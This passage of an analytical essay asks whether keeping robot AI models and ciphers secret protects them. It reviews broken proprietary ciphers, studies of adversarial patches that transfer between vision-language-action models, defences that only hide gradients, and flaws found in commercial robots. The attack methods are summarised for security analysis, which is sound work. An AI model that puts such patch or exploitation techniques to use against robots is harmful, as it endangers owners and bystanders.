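| Megamos Crypto car immobilisers | late 1990s | 2009 in a commercial tool, 2015 in print | 10 to 15 years |
| TETRA radios for police and industry | mid-1990s | 2023 | 28 years |

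The design of KeeLoq, a cipher used in remote controls, became public when a confidential document leaked. Cryptographers published attacks within about a year. In 2008, a team that included researchers at Ruhr University Bochum recovered a manufacturer's master key after gaining physical access to one of its devices. With that key, an attacker who intercepted two transmissions from a remote could copy the remote. KeeLoq's maker, Microchip, later offered products based on AES, a public cipher, but there was no central operator to replace the remotes and receivers people already owned, so many probably stayed in use until they broke.

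Each city that used MIFARE Classic for transport had a central operator. The card's keys were only 48 bits long, and its cipher had other weaknesses. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that an attacker who could communicate with a genuine card reader could recover a secret key in less than a second. They informed the manufacturer, NXP, in March 2008 and planned to publish that October.

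NXP asked a Dutch court to block publication of the article. In July the court in Arnhem refused, reasoning that any damage would come from NXP's sale of a chip with shortcomings, not from the article describing them. London began issuing travel cards with a stronger chip around the end of 2009, and the Dutch transport system changed its new cards in 2011. Both had to keep accepting old cards for some time. Transport for London said it could detect and block a cloned card within a day, so the cipher was not its only protection. Smaller users, such as hotels and offices, had less reason to hurry, and some kept the old cards for many years.

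An English court reached the opposite result over Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys that lets the car start. Three researchers in Birmingham and Nijmegen had found that someone with wireless access to a car and its key could recover the chip's secret cryptographic key. The calculation took only minutes on a laptop for some cars whose makers had chosen weak cryptographic keys. The researchers had told the chip's manufacturer about nine months before a planned presentation in August 2013. Volkswagen obtained an injunction in June. The judge accepted the importance of academic freedom but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars.

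The two cases also differed in how the researchers had learned the design. The Dutch team had studied the cards itself. The Megamos team had taken the cipher from a commercial programming tool, and the judge suspected that the tool's makers had obtained it improperly. The tool had been on sale since 2009, so the injunction blocked publication of the analysis but did not keep the cipher from anyone willing to buy the tool.

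The paper appeared in 2015 with one sentence removed. The delay gave car makers two more years to choose something better for new models, but it did little for cars already on the road, because a secure replacement required new parts in both the car and its keys. Most owners would have had no reason to visit a garage about a problem they had not heard of.

TETRA had the longest period of secrecy and perhaps the worst weakness. The Dutch security company Midnight Blue recovered its ciphers from a radio that anyone could buy. One of them, TEA1, was supposed to use an 80-bit key, but its design reduced the effective length to 32 bits. At 100 million guesses a second, which is an invented but modest rate, the difference is:

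2³² ÷ 10⁸ ≈ 43 seconds

2⁸⁰ ÷ 10⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 380 million years

Someone who recorded radio traffic protected by TEA1 could therefore read it. ETSI, the European body responsible for the standard, rejected the term "backdoor" and said that export controls had determined the cipher's strength. Either way, customers who had not seen the design could not check how strong the cipher was. Reviewers would probably have rejected a public cipher with this shortcut at the first review.

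Midnight Blue informed the Dutch authorities in December 2021 and waited until the summer of 2023 to publish. Manufacturers could fix some of the other flaws with software updates, but users of TEA1 had to switch to another cipher or add another layer of encryption, which can be a large project for a railway or a power company with thousands of radios. Later in 2023, ETSI decided to make the ciphers public, 28 years after introducing them.

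In all four cases, the secret was inside something that outsiders could obtain, much as Kerckhoffs had warned about codebooks on a battlefield. Robot makers sometimes take the same risk. Unitree, for example, has used proprietary encryption.

### Secrets that held

Anyone who looks for secret ciphers will mostly find broken ones, because researchers publish papers when they break a cipher and companies have nothing to announce when theirs survives. The four products above are famous partly because they failed, so they don't show what share of secret designs fail.

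Some secret designs have proved strong. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency designed a cipher called Skipjack, which the government kept classified until 1998. Outside cryptographers then found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but no practical attack on the full cipher. Skipjack remained strong after its design became public, so it had met Kerckhoffs's second requirement even while it was secret. Few companies, however, have as many expert reviewers as the agency did.

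The processors that protect PINs in bank networks are a more ambiguous example. According to Anderson, their designs were relatively obscure, and for most of two decades few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had given the banks a lot of time, but nobody had used it to find and remove the flaws, so they all emerged together. When Citibank sought a court order in 2003 to stop Anderson and two colleagues from discussing the flaws, the researchers published their report just before the hearing, and people downloaded it more than 110,000 times.

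Keeping a design secret can be worthwhile even if the secret eventually gets out. The design of MIFARE Classic stayed secret for about 13 years, which is a respectable time for a cheap travel card. A transport operator that replaces its cards every five years might accept such temporary protection. It would suit a police force less well, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted radio traffic today and read it when the cipher is broken.

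The opposite bias is harder to correct, because a thief or an intelligence agency that breaks a secret cipher has every reason not to publish. Outsiders cannot distinguish an unbroken cipher from one that somebody has broken quietly. Some of the years counted in the table as successful secrecy may therefore be years in which attackers had broken the cipher without the customers knowing. Nobody can work out the true failure rate without a list of all secret ciphers and of everyone who has broken one.

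The best-known failures also come from products sold in the thousands or millions, where Swire's model predicts that secrecy will work badly. They are good evidence about a fleet of identical robots that anyone can buy, but much weaker evidence about one robot in a locked storeroom, where an attacker may never get a second try.

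## Whether keeping a robot model secret protects it

A secret robot model can be as secure as a good cipher only if some part of it works like a key, meaning that attackers cannot guess it and the owner can replace it after a leak.

### What could serve as the key

Most companies build a vision-language-action (VLA) model by taking a public vision-language model and training it further on robot demonstrations. A robot maker could therefore try to keep at least four things secret.

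| Secret | How an attacker might get it | How the maker could change it | Does the change make the old secret useless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Copy them from a robot or server | Retrain the model | Often not |
| Training data | Obtain a leaked copy, or use similar public data | Record new demonstrations and retrain | Probably not |
| Name of the ancestor | Guess from a short list, or read a licence notice | Rebuild the VLA on another public model | Largely, for attacks that depend on the old ancestor |
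| List of failures | Test the robot or a similar model | Repair the failures | Only for failures the repair removes |

A robot model's weights most resemble a cryptographic key, because they are a long string of numbers that nobody could guess. The name of the public model it was built from is much easier to guess. If a vision-language-action (VLA) model could plausibly descend from any of 16 public models (an invented figure), hiding the name provides log₂ 16, or 4, bits of secrecy, compared with 32 bits for the weakened TETRA cipher.

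A failure list is the least like a key, since keeping it secret leaves the failures in place.

### New weights, old weakness

An attack prepared on one model's weights can work against a model with different weights. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in the LIBERO simulator. They used full access to a version of OpenVLA to prepare a picture patch, then showed the patch to OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained descendant whose weights they did not use. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 98.25% to 5.75%. The average success rate of four other versions of OpenVLA-OFT, each trained on one suite of tasks, fell from 97% to 43.5%.

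Retraining raised OpenVLA's ordinary success rate from 76.5% to about 97% but did not remove the weakness. Attacks prepared on stolen weights may therefore still work after a company retrains its model.

In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also had full access to one version of OpenVLA and tried their patch on eleven other models. The table gives the average failure rate for each model family, in percent. CronusVLA predicts actions from several camera frames.

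| Models attacked | No patch | Random noise | Prepared patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three other OpenVLA versions | 28.7 | 33.5 | 99.9 |
| Four UniVLA versions | 5.1 | 6.9 | 73.6 |
| Four CronusVLA versions | 8.3 | 9.6 | 21.1 |
| All eleven | 12.7 | 15.1 | 61.6 |

The average failure rate of 61.6% is not typical of any of the three families. Other versions of OpenVLA failed almost every time, while CronusVLA still completed nearly four in five tasks. Models in the same family can also differ greatly, with failure rates from 25.2% to 100% across UniVLA's four versions. Patches that Fu and colleagues prepared from real-world recordings were about as effective, with a 63.7% failure rate across twelve models, so the attacks did not depend on having the simulator's own images.

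In one of the comparisons, the attack was an ordinary picture, which required no access to any model. The picture made one version of OpenVLA fail 66.2% of the time, compared with 26.8% for random noise. On the other eleven models, it raised the average failure rate only from 15.1% to 19.6%. Keeping a model secret cannot stop this kind of attack, but the picture worked well on only a few models.

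Transfer to π0 was much weaker. The patches from Lu and colleagues reduced its success rate from 92% to 86%, or to 83.5% when prepared on a model trained with real-world recordings. π0 differs from OpenVLA in its design and training data. Some of that small drop may come from the mere presence of a patch, since random noise alone lowered OpenVLA's success rate by almost five points in the same study.

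This evidence doesn't show that π0 is robust. Xu and colleagues had access to π0's image and text encoders, and their patches made it fail 46% of the time. The attacker's lack of access to π0 or a closely related model protected it from the OpenVLA patches, but π0's weights are public.

All the figures above come from simulation, including some that Lu and colleagues label "physical" because the patch came from a model trained on real-world data. Their only test on a real robot covered three tasks, repeated three times, and the robot failed every time with the patch in view. This is worrying, but they report no comparison with a plain patch, so the failures might be partly due to having an unfamiliar object in the scene.

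### Secrecy for only part of the model

Some companies train their own language model for planning but use a public image encoder. *ADVEDM* (2025) examined attackers who had access only to the encoder. The targets were vision-language models that write plans for a robot arm, and other software turns those plans into movements. The team took 100 photographs of objects on a table and altered them digitally. One version of the attack made the model overlook an object, and the other made it detect an object that was not there. The plans went wrong in the intended way in 68.8% and 64.5% of cases, respectively.

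Keeping the language model secret therefore gave limited protection. However, an attacker would have to alter images between the camera and the model, and anyone with that access may have simpler ways to interfere. The team left attacks with physical objects to future work.

In a separate test, the attackers had no access to any part of three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Newer versions have since replaced all three. The attack still removed the chosen object from the models' descriptions in 57.7% of cases, compared with 76.8% when the attackers had the encoder. Secrecy probably protects models more than this gap suggests, because the team allowed larger changes to the images in the commercial test. The models were describing everyday photographs, so the test provides little evidence of how often a robot would move wrongly.

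### An attacker who knows only the ancestor

The attackers in these studies usually had a robot model or a working part of the target. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who had neither. This attacker had only a public collection of images with instructions and Prismatic-7B, the public model from which OpenVLA and UniVLA both descend. The team prepared patches on Prismatic-7B and tested them on the two VLAs in simulation.

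Each patch covered 5% of the camera image at a random location. The team ran 500 episodes for each of the four LIBERO suites and averaged the results over five patches of each kind. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Patch in view | OpenVLA | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75 | 93.08 |
| Plain grey | 48.15 | 74.35 |
| Random noise | 48.98 | 67.55 |
| Prepared on the ancestor | 32.90–41.40 | 45.95–56.50 |

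A headline could truthfully report that a patch cut OpenVLA's success from 68.75% to about 33%. Much of that loss has nothing to do with knowing the ancestor, because a plain grey square also blocks part of the view. For the strongest type of patch, prepared with LIBERO images, the loss splits into:

obstruction: 68.75 − 48.15 = 20.60 points

knowledge: 48.15 − 33.20 = 14.95 points

Obstruction therefore accounts for about 58% of the damage to OpenVLA. UniVLA lost 18.7 points with the grey square and another 28.4 with the strongest patch. But random noise, which also requires no knowledge, harmed UniVLA more than the grey square. Measured against noise, knowledge of the ancestor accounts for 21.6 points of UniVLA's loss.

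The size of the obstruction effect depends on where the patch is placed. Lu and colleagues chose positions that did not cover objects in the scene, and noise lowered OpenVLA's score by only 4.8 points. Pang and colleagues placed patches at random, so some probably hid the object the arm was supposed to pick up. A study that does not test a plain patch for comparison can greatly overstate the value of an attacker's knowledge.

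The prepared patch's advantage over noise was largest on the Spatial suite, at 27.2 points, and smallest on the Long suite, at 8.3. The team attributes this to the precise positioning that spatial tasks require. I am not convinced, because OpenVLA completed only 21.5% of the Long tasks with noise in view, so the patch could lower that rate by at most 21.5 points. The patch removed nearly the same share of the remaining successes on both suites, 41% on Spatial and 39% on Long.

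Access to the training data mattered even less. OpenVLA's success rate was 33.2% against patches prepared with LIBERO images and 32.9% against patches prepared with unrelated real-world images. In this experiment, hiding which tasks the robot was trained on would not have protected it.

#### Where the effect fades

Knowing which public model OpenVLA was built from mattered. The team prepared the same type of patch on two other public models and tested it on OpenVLA. LLaVA-1.5 shares OpenVLA's underlying language model but has a different image encoder. PaliGemma has a different language model and lacks OpenVLA's combination of image encoders.

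| Model used to prepare the patch | OpenVLA success (%) |
|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B, the direct ancestor | 33.20 |
| LLaVA-1.5, partly related | 43.78 |
| PaliGemma, more distant | 48.73 |
| None (random noise) | 48.98 |

A patch from the wrong model was at best about a third as useful as one from the ancestor, and a patch from PaliGemma was no better than noise. If a company rebuilt its robot on a distant ancestor after a leak, old patches would probably lose most of their extra effect, but the company would have to train and test a new VLA, which takes far longer than changing a password.

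The effect nearly vanished for π0.5, even though the team used its true ancestor, PaliGemma. π0.5 succeeded 96.6% of the time without a patch, 94.4% with a plain grey patch and between 92.2% and 93.9% with the prepared patches. Pang and colleagues offer two explanations. The developers of π0.5 changed much of the ancestor during training, and π0.5 refines each movement over several steps, which may smooth out errors. The experiment did not test these explanations separately.

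Patches prepared on OpenVLA, which has a different ancestor, did more harm to π0.5 than patches prepared on its own ancestor. They reduced its success rate to 87.7%, or 82.9% with real-world images. An attacker may therefore learn more from another finished robot model than from the target's ancestor. Resisting patches also does not protect π0.5 from everything else. The search by Liu, Ruan and colleagues made it fail 86% of the time by turning an object.

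Pang and colleagues tested complete tasks only in simulation, though they also ran checks on still real-world photographs. Nobody has yet shown that an ancestor-only patch works on a physical robot. Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that concealing the ancestor would "considerably" reduce the opportunity for attack.

### Published attacks on commercial cars

Studies of traffic-sign recognition offer better evidence about closed products because they have tested published attacks on cars that people can buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four vehicle models from leading US brands. They used printed patches meant to stop a car from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. They had access to public sign-recognition models but not to the software in the cars.

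The team tested 30 combinations of sign, attack method, public model and vehicle. The patch had no effect in 28 of them. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor copying of the attacks does not explain the gap, because when the team repeated three of them on the models from the original papers, two gave nearly the same results and the third did better than in the original paper.

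But in some cases the patch worked every time against a particular function of a car, even though the original paper for one of these had reported a success rate below 20%. Tests on open models can therefore underestimate an attack's success on commercial cars as well as overestimate it. An older study, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), also reported consistent success against a commercial system in real driving conditions, without access to its internals. Both results can be true, because we can't infer how common vulnerable cars are from a single example.

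Secrecy may not be the main reason the attacks failed. Wang and colleagues found that the commercial systems commonly remember a sign and its location until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, a patch has to work at every moment when the car might otherwise detect it. A fake sign has to fool the car only once. If a patch works with probability p at each of n moments, and the moments are independent, then:

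P(real sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over 20 moments, a patch with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment has only a 12% chance of hiding it at all 20, while a fake sign with a 10% chance of working at each moment has an 88% chance of working at least once. These figures assume the moments are independent, but successive camera images are similar, so the true difference is probably smaller.

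Wang and colleagues used a fuller version of this calculation to re-examine older attacks. Some attacks' success rates fell from a reported 50% to 90%, roughly, to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the recognition model. A car's memory for signs would therefore still help if everyone knew about it, although it makes fake signs more of a problem.

An attack's success rate against an open model is thus good evidence of a weakness in that model, but poor evidence about a closed product that contains it. Researchers who want to claim that an attack threatens commercial robots need to test it on some. Companies that say their closed robots are safe also need to test them, because an attack prepared on public models may have failed for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The comparison with cars is also imperfect, because a secret VLA may be more closely related to a public model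 than these sign-recognition systems were, which would make transfer easier.

### Defences that hide useful signals

Developers of image classifiers have already made the mistake of assuming a model was safe because an attack failed. Many attacks rely on the gradient, which shows how much the model's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. An attacker with full access to the model can calculate the gradient and use it to adjust the image. If a defence makes the gradient useless, the attack fails and the model appears robust.

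In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine had claimed, without formal proof, that their defences protected against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, and the team found ways around this.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways defences can make a model's gradient unreliable or unusable. Some include a calculation for which the gradient does not exist or is wrong. Others change the model or the image at random each time the model runs. A third group runs the model repeatedly, feeding each output into the next round, which makes the gradient too large or too small to use.

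Of the defences discussed here, the random ones are most like a secret key, because nobody knows in advance which change the model will make. But an attacker does not need to know this if the same altered image works for most of the possible changes. With a proper cipher, a guess that is close to the key does not help the attacker.

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that hiding the gradient makes harmful images harder to find but doesn't remove them. It adds that a defence is probably hiding the gradient if attackers without access to the model succeed where attackers with full access fail, since extra access should never make an attacker worse off.

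Researchers began using a list of five such signs to decide whether a defence was genuine. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all five checks and still depend on a hidden gradient, particularly if it works by adding random noise. Relying on the list had therefore created some false confidence in defences.

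A company that keeps its weights secret also hides the gradient from outsiders, but attackers can get around that by calculating a gradient on a related public model, as in the ancestor study. If the company hires testers without giving them the weights, it may repeat the mistake of 2018. The testers' failure could mean that the robot is robust, or only that they lacked information a better-prepared attacker might have.

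π0.5 needs particular care in such tests, because refining a movement over many steps resembles the repeated calculations in the textbook's third group. Hidden gradients cannot explain why the PaliGemma patches failed, since Pang and colleagues never calculated a gradient through π0.5. They could, however, mislead a tester who had full access and relied on a standard attack.

### Two identical robots

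Suppose two companies sell the same robot arm running the same copy of OpenVLA. One discloses that the model descends from Prismatic-7B, and the other keeps this secret. An attacker can place one patch in front of either robot. If the figures from Pang and colleagues apply, the first company's robot fails 66.8% of the time.

An attacker who knows nothing about the undisclosed robot can use random noise, which makes it fail 51% of the time. Secrecy is then worth almost 16 points. But the attacker can also guess. If Prismatic-7B, LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma seem equally likely, a patch from one of them chosen at random gives an average failure rate of:

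(66.8 + 56.2 + 51.3) ÷ 3 ≈ 58.1%

The value of secrecy drops to about 9 points. It would drop further if the attacker knew which public models robot companies usually choose, and to zero if a former employee named the model.

Finding the ancestor by experiment would be slow, because the failure rates of the Prismatic and LLaVA patches differ by only about 11 percentage points. Distinguishing between them reliably would take roughly 330 attempts with each. Someone who had bought the robot could probably find the ancestor's name more quickly by searching the robot's software.

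Secrecy also puts owners at a disadvantage. When researchers report a new weakness in Prismatic-7B, owners of the disclosed robot can see that their robot may be affected and ask for a test. Owners of the undisclosed robot have to rely on the company to notice and tell them. Pang and colleagues suggest that defenders could collect patches for each ancestor and use them to test and retrain every VLA descended from it, but they did not try this. The company keeping the secret could do it privately, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

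If disclosure led to a repair that the secretive company did not make, the repair would have to lower the failure rate by about 9 points to offset the attacker's better information. That seems achievable, since retraining by Xu and colleagues lowered OpenVLA's failure rate under their own patches by 34 points, but nobody knows whether it would work as well against patches from the ancestor. If both companies made the same repair, the undisclosed robot would keep any advantage that secrecy still gave it.

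That advantage applies only to attacks that depend on knowing the ancestor. A plain grey square requires no such knowledge, and both robots would fail about half the time with one in view.

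## Undisclosed flaws in commercial robots

A patch or a grey square exploits something that a robot's model learned badly. Many commercial robots also have software flaws, which an attacker can use without knowing anything about the model. Manufacturers rarely publish the software, so the public mostly learns about its flaws when a security researcher buys a robot and examines it.

### From the 2017 study to the 2026 study

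In 2017, Cesar Cerrudo and Lucas Apa of the security company IOActive examined more than a dozen robots from SoftBank, Universal Robots, UBTECH, Rethink Robotics and others. IOActive announced nearly 50 vulnerabilities, including insecure communications, weak cryptography and problems with authentication, the check on who is sending a command. In IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), Apa recalls that four of the six vendors replied, but two promised repairs they never made, and one flaw took more than a year to patch.

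Few other people were looking for security flaws in robots at the time. According to *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019), no vulnerability database held more than a few dozen entries about robots, so a single study had found about as many flaws as any database listed for the whole industry.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of three consumer robots using CAI, an AI tool that searches for security flaws. Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, a Spanish robot security company, and Apa was a co-author. The team gave CAI each product's name and access to the machine, but no manuals or earlier research. Human operators guided the work and stepped in when tests reached the vendors' servers.

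| Robot | Flaws | Access the attacker needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | The same local network as one mower | Full control of that mower, and the ability to send commands to 267 others |
| Hypershell X powered exoskeleton | 12 | Bluetooth range | The device accepted commands from strangers, and its command set includes motor control |
| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | Bluetooth range | Control of its movement, and potentially of the suction that holds it to the glass |

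The team rated 30 of the 38 flaws critical or high. It identified two of the exoskeleton flaws by reading the code, without a working attack, and saw one problem with the window cleaner's cloud service only once and could not reproduce it. According to IOActive's article, an attacker could reach the exoskeleton's motor commands from 70 metres away, but in the paper that distance comes from the data sheet of a radio module in the window cleaner, and nobody reports having measured it.

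All three robots lacked basic authentication, and IOActive concludes that the industry has hardly improved since 2017. Three robots are a small basis for that. Even if the team had picked them at random, all three would share the defect about one time in twenty if only 37% of consumer robots had it:

0.37³ ≈ 0.05

The two studies also looked at different products. Universal Robots, one of the companies in the 2017 study, handled a critical flaw in 2026 as researchers hope companies will. According to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*, Vera Mens of the security firm Claroty reported the flaw through the US authorities, and Universal Robots released a patch.

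Both firms behind the 2026 study make money from concern about robot security. Alias Robotics makes a defensive product called the Robot Immune System, and the paper argues that such systems must evolve to use AI. IOActive sells security assessments, and its article ends by inviting readers to get in touch. These interests are a reason to doubt the more sweeping claims about the market, but less of a reason to doubt the individual findings. If Hookii's mower does require a password, for example, the company could easily show it.

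### How the manufacturers replied

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to report the flaws to all three manufacturers. Hypershell answered that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". The team says it is withholding exploitation details until patches exist, but a company that refuses reports may never release a patch. If Hypershell repairs nothing, publication cannot meet the break-even condition through repairs, though it can still help shoppers choose a different exoskeleton or persuade owners not to wear Hypershell's in a crowd.

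A company can also answer a report and still reject it. Andreas Makris, an independent researcher, gained control of every active Yarbo lawnmower. The machines weigh over 200 pounds and have blades. According to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*, Yarbo told him the access was a deliberate design decision that helped it support customers. After Makris went to a journalist, Yarbo fixed some flaws in its app but did not fix the more serious ones in the mowers' software.

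### How much expertise the AI tool replaced

The abstract of the 2026 study says that finding the 38 flaws would once have taken months. Its own comparison is more modest. CAI needed about 7 hours in total, and the team estimates that experts would have needed 33:

33 ÷ 7 ≈ 4.7

This is the difference between a working day and a working week, though the team says the times are approximate and do not come from controlled measurements. A separate human-led team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours, so an expert could have broken into it in an afternoon without CAI.

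IOActive's article goes further and says that the expertise is now in AI systems "that anyone can run". The study did not test this, because the people guiding CAI were robot security specialists. A proper test would compare novices with and without the tool.

An accidental discovery in February 2026 is closer to the case of an outsider finding a flaw. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* describes how Sammy Azdoufal, an independent engineer, used AI to help him build a remote-control app for his DJI vacuum cleaner and gained access to about 6,700 of them, including live video and floor plans. DJI, which had already begun work on a fix, paid a $30,000 reward. Azdoufal wasn't looking for a flaw, which suggests that finding this one required little security training. But he was an engineer, and the news doesn't cover people who try the same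 thing and fail.

A study outside robotics gives a better idea of what work people still do when AI searches for flaws. Researchers at the security company Forescout used AI models to search ten pieces of networking software found in industrial and medical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) reports that the automated analysis took 10 hours and the checking about 80, compared with some nine months of manual analysis in an earlier project. The system produced 312 distinct suspected flaws, of which 99 were real. The researchers had written 32 search rules based on their past investigations, and the 90 hours exclude the time they spent building the system. Expertise was still necessary, but the specialists supplied much of it in advance and could reuse it on each new product.

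In Forescout's study, automated inspection of software whose source code was unavailable cost about six times as much as inspection of open code and took twice as long. In Anderson's proof that open and closed systems are equivalent, secrecy slows attackers and defenders by the same factor. A manufacturer that has its own source code is not slowed in this way, so it can search for flaws more cheaply than an attacker can. Secrecy therefore gives the manufacturer an advantage only if it searches, and the advantage is small because the AI models for the entire Forescout study cost no more than about $2,300.

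Finding more flaws has not so far led to a matching number of attacks. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities that people found with AI help in the first half of 2026. Attackers are confirmed to have exploited only 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. They may have exploited others undetected, but they seem to have had little interest in most of them.

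### One key for every Unitree robot

Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer of humanoid and four-legged robots, offers a better test of secrecy than the mowers because it built real protection into its products. It encrypts the configuration files of its G1 humanoid with a private scheme called FMX. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) had access to the robot and its software, and examined the scheme in an earlier paper whose main title is also *Cybersecurity AI*. The scheme has two layers, and they found a different mistake in each.

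The outer layer uses Blowfish, a cipher whose design anyone can read, with a 128-bit key that nobody could guess. But Unitree put the same key in all the G1 robots the team checked, so the team could read it from one robot and unlock that layer on the others. This was poor key management. If it takes c hours to extract a key from one robot, the work needed to unlock N robots is:

separate keys: N × c

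one shared key: c

If each robot took 40 hours (an invented figure), a fleet of a thousand would take 40,000 hours with separate keys and 40 hours with a shared key.

The paper calls this a violation of Kerckhoffs's principle. That seems slightly inaccurate for the outer layer, because the principle allows a designer to rely on a secret key, as Unitree did. But a key inside every robot on sale is as exposed as a secret design, and as hard to replace.

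Unitree relied on obscurity for the inner layer. This layer disguises the data with a stream of numbers from a simple generator, and anyone who knows the generator and its starting number can reproduce the stream. The researchers identified the generator but only partly worked out how the robot chooses the starting number, so the secret partly held, and it held better than the layer with the strong cipher. It would probably not hold for long, because there are only 2³² possible starting numbers, the same as the number of possible keys for the weakened TETRA cipher. The team thought it feasible to try them all but did not finish doing so. A public review would have caught this problem before the robot went on sale.

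Breaking the outer layer let the researchers inspect the rest of the G1's security, but did not by itself let anyone steer the robot. They judged that security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. In their comparison table, they list the G1 as having no secrets written into its software, which contradicts their account of the shared key. Attackers could take control through a separate flaw in the Bluetooth setup, which Makris and Finisterre published as UniPwn. The encryption there also relied on a key common to the whole fleet.

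Shared secrets of this kind also appear in much simpler protections. Hookii's mowers all used the same login details for the company's server, which is how access to one mower led to access to 267 more. Yarbo's mowers shared one administrator password. Owners could change it, but the next update restored the original, so the password was effectively permanent.

### What a database of known flaws leaves out

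On 2 December 2026, security researchers connected with the DEF CON conference, who call themselves the Robotic Hacking Community, opened a public database of flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) summarises the group's first analysis. Of the 255 records about robots, 127 (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. An attacker could exploit 167 of the robot flaws over a network without logging in or needing a user to do anything. The group judged that 81 could have serious effects on physical safety, based on its own analysis rather than actual attacks.

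The security company VicOne helped build the database and has its own interest in the subject. VicOne (2026) describes itself as a leader in security for physical AI. According to a profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, the company's researchers organised the Robotic Hacking Village.

The 49.8% may understate the share of flaws that companies have repaired. Some of the other 128 are probably still open. Spain's cybersecurity agency, for instance, had no solution to report for three serious flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces. But a manufacturer can also repair a flaw quietly. SharkNinja changed its cloud service to correct a fault that let one of its robot vacuums command others, and owners did not have to install anything. If the researcher had not recorded the repair, outsiders might have found no trace of it. AI software often has public code,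 where anyone can see a correction, so some of the gap between robots and AI software may come from repairs to AI software being easier to see.

Quiet repairs would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. For robots to reach 90%, manufacturers would need to have fixed about 80% of the unconfirmed cases without leaving evidence:

(0.90 × 255 − 127) ÷ 128 ≈ 0.80

Robots therefore probably do lag behind. A fix also protects a robot only after the owner installs it, so the share of robots in use that are safe from a given flaw may be lower than any of these percentages.

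Undisclosed flaws are harder to count. A flaw enters the database only if someone examines the robot, finds the flaw and makes it public. In IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, Mayoral-Vilches says researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A long list of Unitree flaws therefore partly reflects the price of the robots, while an expensive surgical robot with no entries may be secure or may never have been examined. A list compiled only from CVE, the international catalogue of vulnerabilities, would also miss some published flaws. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose not to request CVE numbers for any of their 38 because they think the catalogue does little to get products repaired.

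Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and solve it by catching fish twice. If two independent searches of the same product find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m of those are the same, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Forescout's figures can be used to estimate how many flaws remain hidden. Earlier research supplied 82 known flaws for comparison, the AI system confirmed 99, and 33 were on both lists. That gives an estimated total of 82 × 99 ÷ 33, or 246 flaws. The two searches together had found 148, so about 100 would remain hidden.

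This estimate is very rough. Three of the ten pieces of software had not been part of the earlier project, which inflates the total. Two searches also tend to find the same easy flaws, which lowers the estimate, and the AI system was weak at finding design errors that a patient attacker might prefer. The robot database doesn't allow even a rough estimate, because it combines single searches of different products. If the number of entries doubled next year, that could mean that robots had become worse or that twice as many people had looked.

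Attackers already know about some undisclosed flaws. According to Joos, VulnCheck found that about 23% of the flaws with confirmed exploitation in the first half of 2026 were exploited on or before the day they were disclosed. Withholding those flaws longer would not have kept them from the attackers already using them.

### An open framework with a critical flaw

Secrecy may not be the main reason for bad robot security, because open-source robot software can also have severe flaws. LeRobot is an open-source platform for training and running robot models, published by the AI company Hugging Face. It has nearly 24,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough measure of popularity (The Hacker News, 2026). A user can run the robot's model on a separate computer, which receives the robot's observations and sends back actions. A flaw in LeRobot, CVE-2026-25874, let anyone who could reach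 that computer over a network run their own programs on it without a password. It scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

In January 2026, LeRobot's technical lead, Steven Palma, acknowledged the report on the project's issue tracker. Doolpa (2026), a small technology site, quotes him saying that LeRobot had been mainly a research tool and that deployment security "hasn't been a strong focus until now". The catalogue entry appeared on 23 April. A day later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in MITRE's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) that an attack had a working demonstration and that attackers could automate the attack.

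There was still no patch on 28 April, according to a machine-written summary, OECD's *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution* (2026). That was at least twelve weeks after Palma's reply. The developers planned a fix for version 0.6.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), a record last changed on 16 July, lists versions up to 0.5.1 as affected. This is consistent with a fix in 0.6.0 but doesn't confirm that one was released or when.

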